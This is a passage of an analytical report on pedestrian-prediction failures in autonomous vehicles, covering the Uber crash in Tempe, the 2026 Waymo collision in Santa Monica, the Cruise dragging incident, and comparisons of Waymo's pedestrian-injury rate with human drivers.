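| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
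| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

At first detection, the car was about 107 m away and travelling at 71 km/h. By the earlier formula, it needed 38 m to stop firmly and 71 m to stop comfortably. A correct forecast made up to about two seconds before impact would have let it stop.

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's class. Without them it had no movement to extrapolate, so it predicted the woman would stay where she was. When it had classified an object as a vehicle or bicycle in a lane for long enough to build up a history, it assumed the object would follow that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it didn't assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk.

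Judging from the road's dimensions, she covered about 9 m between the first detection and the impact, at about 1.6 m/s. If the software had kept a record of her positions and assumed constant velocity, it would have predicted that she would walk into the car's lane, without having to infer her intentions.

The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 s before impact, but then held back from braking for one second. Uber had added this pause, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software could brake hard, at up to 7 m/s², only if doing so would prevent the collision, not merely make it less severe. It sounded an alert and began a gradual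 slowdown 0.2 s before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

Removing the one-second pause would not have been enough to save her. Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 s to reach full braking. If it had started braking under that limit 1.2 s before impact, it would still have hit her at roughly 56 km/h. Under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted afterwards, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h. These estimates assume that the brakes respond immediately.

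Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

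**Human oversight.** The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked away about 6 s before the crash and looked up about 1 s before it. A police officer who later drove the same car slowly towards a person in similar dark clothing could see them from 194 m. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one a few months earlier.

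The video also shows the woman looking over her right shoulder towards the car about a second before impact. By then it was too late to stop, so detecting the look would not have prevented the crash. The dashcam footage shows her only for the last two seconds, so it doesn't show where she looked earlier. The investigators couldn't determine whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that strongly indicated impairment.

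The crash shows why a planner needs probabilities and not just the most likely class. If the software had assigned even a 10% chance that the unknown object would keep moving across the road, the illustrative rule would have required the car to slow, because 10% is 100 times the threshold. Instead, each wrong classification led to a forecast that she would stay out of the car's way, and the car didn't slow for her.

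Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object, to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere, and to brake without the pause. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away and braked in time. The company reported no rise in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, whereas the car in Tempe had been travelling at over 70 km/h.

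### Santa Monica, 2026: hidden until the last moment

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings, and the board had not published a final report as of September 2026.

The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school at about 8:30 am. It was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone, about 12 m past the end of a 15 mph zone. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on the side away from the Waymo car, went towards that vehicle's front, and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but struck her with the area around its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries and didn't need to go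 to hospital by ambulance.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a separate inquiry, gives a slightly different account, in which the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

Neither agency has said how far away the car was when the girl came into view. To illustrate how much speed and reaction time matter, suppose it was 7 m away. The table gives the speed at which a car would hit her if it braked at 7 m/s² after the reaction time. The driver's 1.5 s is the average reaction time given earlier.

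| Approach speed | Car that responds in 0.5 s | Driver who responds in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 37 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 24 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 17 mph (27 km/h) | 13 km/h | 27 km/h |
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | Stops in time | 24 km/h |

With that clear view, the car's quick response would have halved the impact speed, and driving 2 mph slower would have avoided the collision. With a shorter view, even 15 mph would have been too fast.

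Reading the girl's body cues would probably have made little difference. A stopped vehicle hid her while she was getting ready to cross, so the car's sensors may have had no view of her posture or gaze. Once she came out, her movement alone was enough to tell that she was crossing.

The useful evidence was that the car was beside a school at drop-off time, next to a line of stopped vehicles that children might be getting out of. NHTSA is therefore asking whether the car drove cautiously enough for the place and time, including whether it kept to the posted speed limits.

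### Other investigated crashes

In October 2023 in San Francisco, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that the Cruise car dragged her and probably injured her further. No reading of her posture could have predicted that another car would throw her. To avoid dragging her after the collision, the software had to locate her, not predict her intent. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month.

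Body cues are least reliable for some of the people who are most at risk. In 2018 the NTSB published a study of 15 fatal pedestrian crashes that happened on ordinary roads in 2016. Alcohol or other drugs impaired the pedestrian's decisions in six. Nine happened at night or in twilight, when a camera has most trouble recording where someone is looking. These 15 cases aren't a representative sample, but a model trained on sober people in daylight would have little training data on pedestrians like these.

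### How often driverless cars injure pedestrians

Waymo publishes the largest comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so its cars had 93% fewer. The seven presumably include the Santa Monica collision.

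Seven is a small number, so if Waymo repeated those miles with the same underlying risk, the count could easily be a few higher or lower. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 84% to 97%, and the company marks the difference as statistically significant.

The human figure is more uncertain. Waymo's crash count comes from federally required reports, while the human count comes from police records. Waymo raises the human figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and have more crashes.

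Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, read reports of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test cars from several companies. They judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, then made an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless crashes with police records. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, they counted one pedestrian crash for Waymo, a rate 76% below that of human drivers. The confidence interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher, so the pedestrian result is inconclusive. For all types of crash together, Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75% lower, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

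The institute's rate for human drivers was 0.084 pedestrian crashes per million miles, about a quarter of the 0.34 in Waymo's benchmark. The institute did not correct for unreported crashes and averaged over all surface streets in each urban area. The table shows how Waymo's seven injury crashes compare with different figures for human drivers.

| Human figure | Crashes expected over 271.3 million miles | Waymo's reduction (95% interval) |
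|---|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 93 | 93% (84–97%) |
| The same, without the correction for unreported crashes | 63 | 89% (77–96%) |
| The institute's average for surface streets | 23 | 69% (37–88%) |

The last row is probably unfair to Waymo, because its cars spend more of their time on busy city streets than the average driver does, and because its seven crashes may include some that nobody would have reported to the police. Even so, its cars injured clearly fewer pedestrians than that figure predicts. The size of the reduction is much less certain.

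Other criticisms of such comparisons matter less for pedestrians or can't yet be settled:

- **Empty cars.** Teoh and colleagues found that about half of the Waymo cars in their sample had nobody inside, which lowers injury counts. But it can't explain why fewer pedestrians get hurt, since they are outside the car.
- **Slower roads.** Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that sample happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, although the police records often gave no limit. Waymo's weighting by location deals with some of this.
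- **Time of day.** Crashes are more common late at night, and Waymo says it lacks the data on human mileage to adjust for that.
- **The standard of comparison.** The human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They show how Waymo compares with people as they drive, not with a careful driver.

The mileage is too low to compare deaths. At the rate in the institute's data, human drivers would have about one fatal crash of any kind in 50 million miles, so having none over that distance is almost no evidence of a difference. Most other operators publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

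### The argument from caution

A driverless car doesn't look at a phone, get drunk or tire. If it keeps its speed down and can start braking within about half a second, it may not need to read people's intentions well. On this view, most of the safety comes from attention and low speed, and better forecasts from posture and gaze are a smaller improvement.

The evidence fits this view fairly well. In Tempe, a simple forecast and a willingness to slow for an unidentified object would have been enough. In Santa Monica, a lower speed could have helped, but a system that reads posture could not have. Waymo says its cars regularly encounter pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind parked cars, and argues that its crash rates would not be so low if the cars couldn't handle them.

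Caution doesn't seem to have made Waymo's cars more likely to be hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver rear-ended a Waymo car, and two in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle. Waymo's cars were rear-ended at a 40% lower rate than human drivers, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. In Waymo's own data, front-to-rear crashes that caused an injury were 48% less common than for human drivers. That reduction is much smaller than the one for pedestrians, and these 88 crashes make up about half of all the injury crashes Waymo's cars had. The data don't show how many of the 88 followed unnecessary braking.

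But the injury rate measures the whole system, so a low rate doesn't show whether the cars read intent well or read it badly and make up for it. Waymo's cars may read people quite well, given their keypoints and the scale of their training data. To separate the effect of reading posture from the rest of the system, engineers would have to replay the same encounters without the posture information and count the extra collisions and hard stops.

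Injuries are also too rare to reveal much about forecasting. Waymo's benchmark works out to one pedestrian injury crash every 2.9 million miles of human driving. If a driver passes ten people near the road in each mile, about one pass in 29 million ends in an injury. The rate is this low partly because drivers notice who is about to step out, partly because they slow down, and largely because pedestrians look after themselves, so a car could misjudge thousands of people a day without injuring any of them.

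Caution becomes less practical as speed rises. A comfortable stop from 70 km/h takes about 70 m, nearly twice as far as from 50 km/h. To be able to stop gently for everyone near the kerb on a fast road, a car would have to start slowing when they were still much too far away for any current method to read their posture. It would have to either drive well below the speed of the traffic around it or rely on the forecast that they will stay where they are.

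Other parts of the software can also undo a cautious decision. In the school-bus recall, cars that had already stopped set off again because of a wrong prediction about another vehicle.

Reading intent better would mostly reduce the time a car loses to caution. If slowing down adds 0.7 s per person, a car that slowed for 20 people on one street would lose 14 s, and one that could safely avoid slowing for half of them would lose 7 s. Better reading of intent would also help in a smaller number of dangerous cases, where a person in plain view at the kerb steps out without noticing the car. Even then, a car that is already travelling slowly needs less warning.
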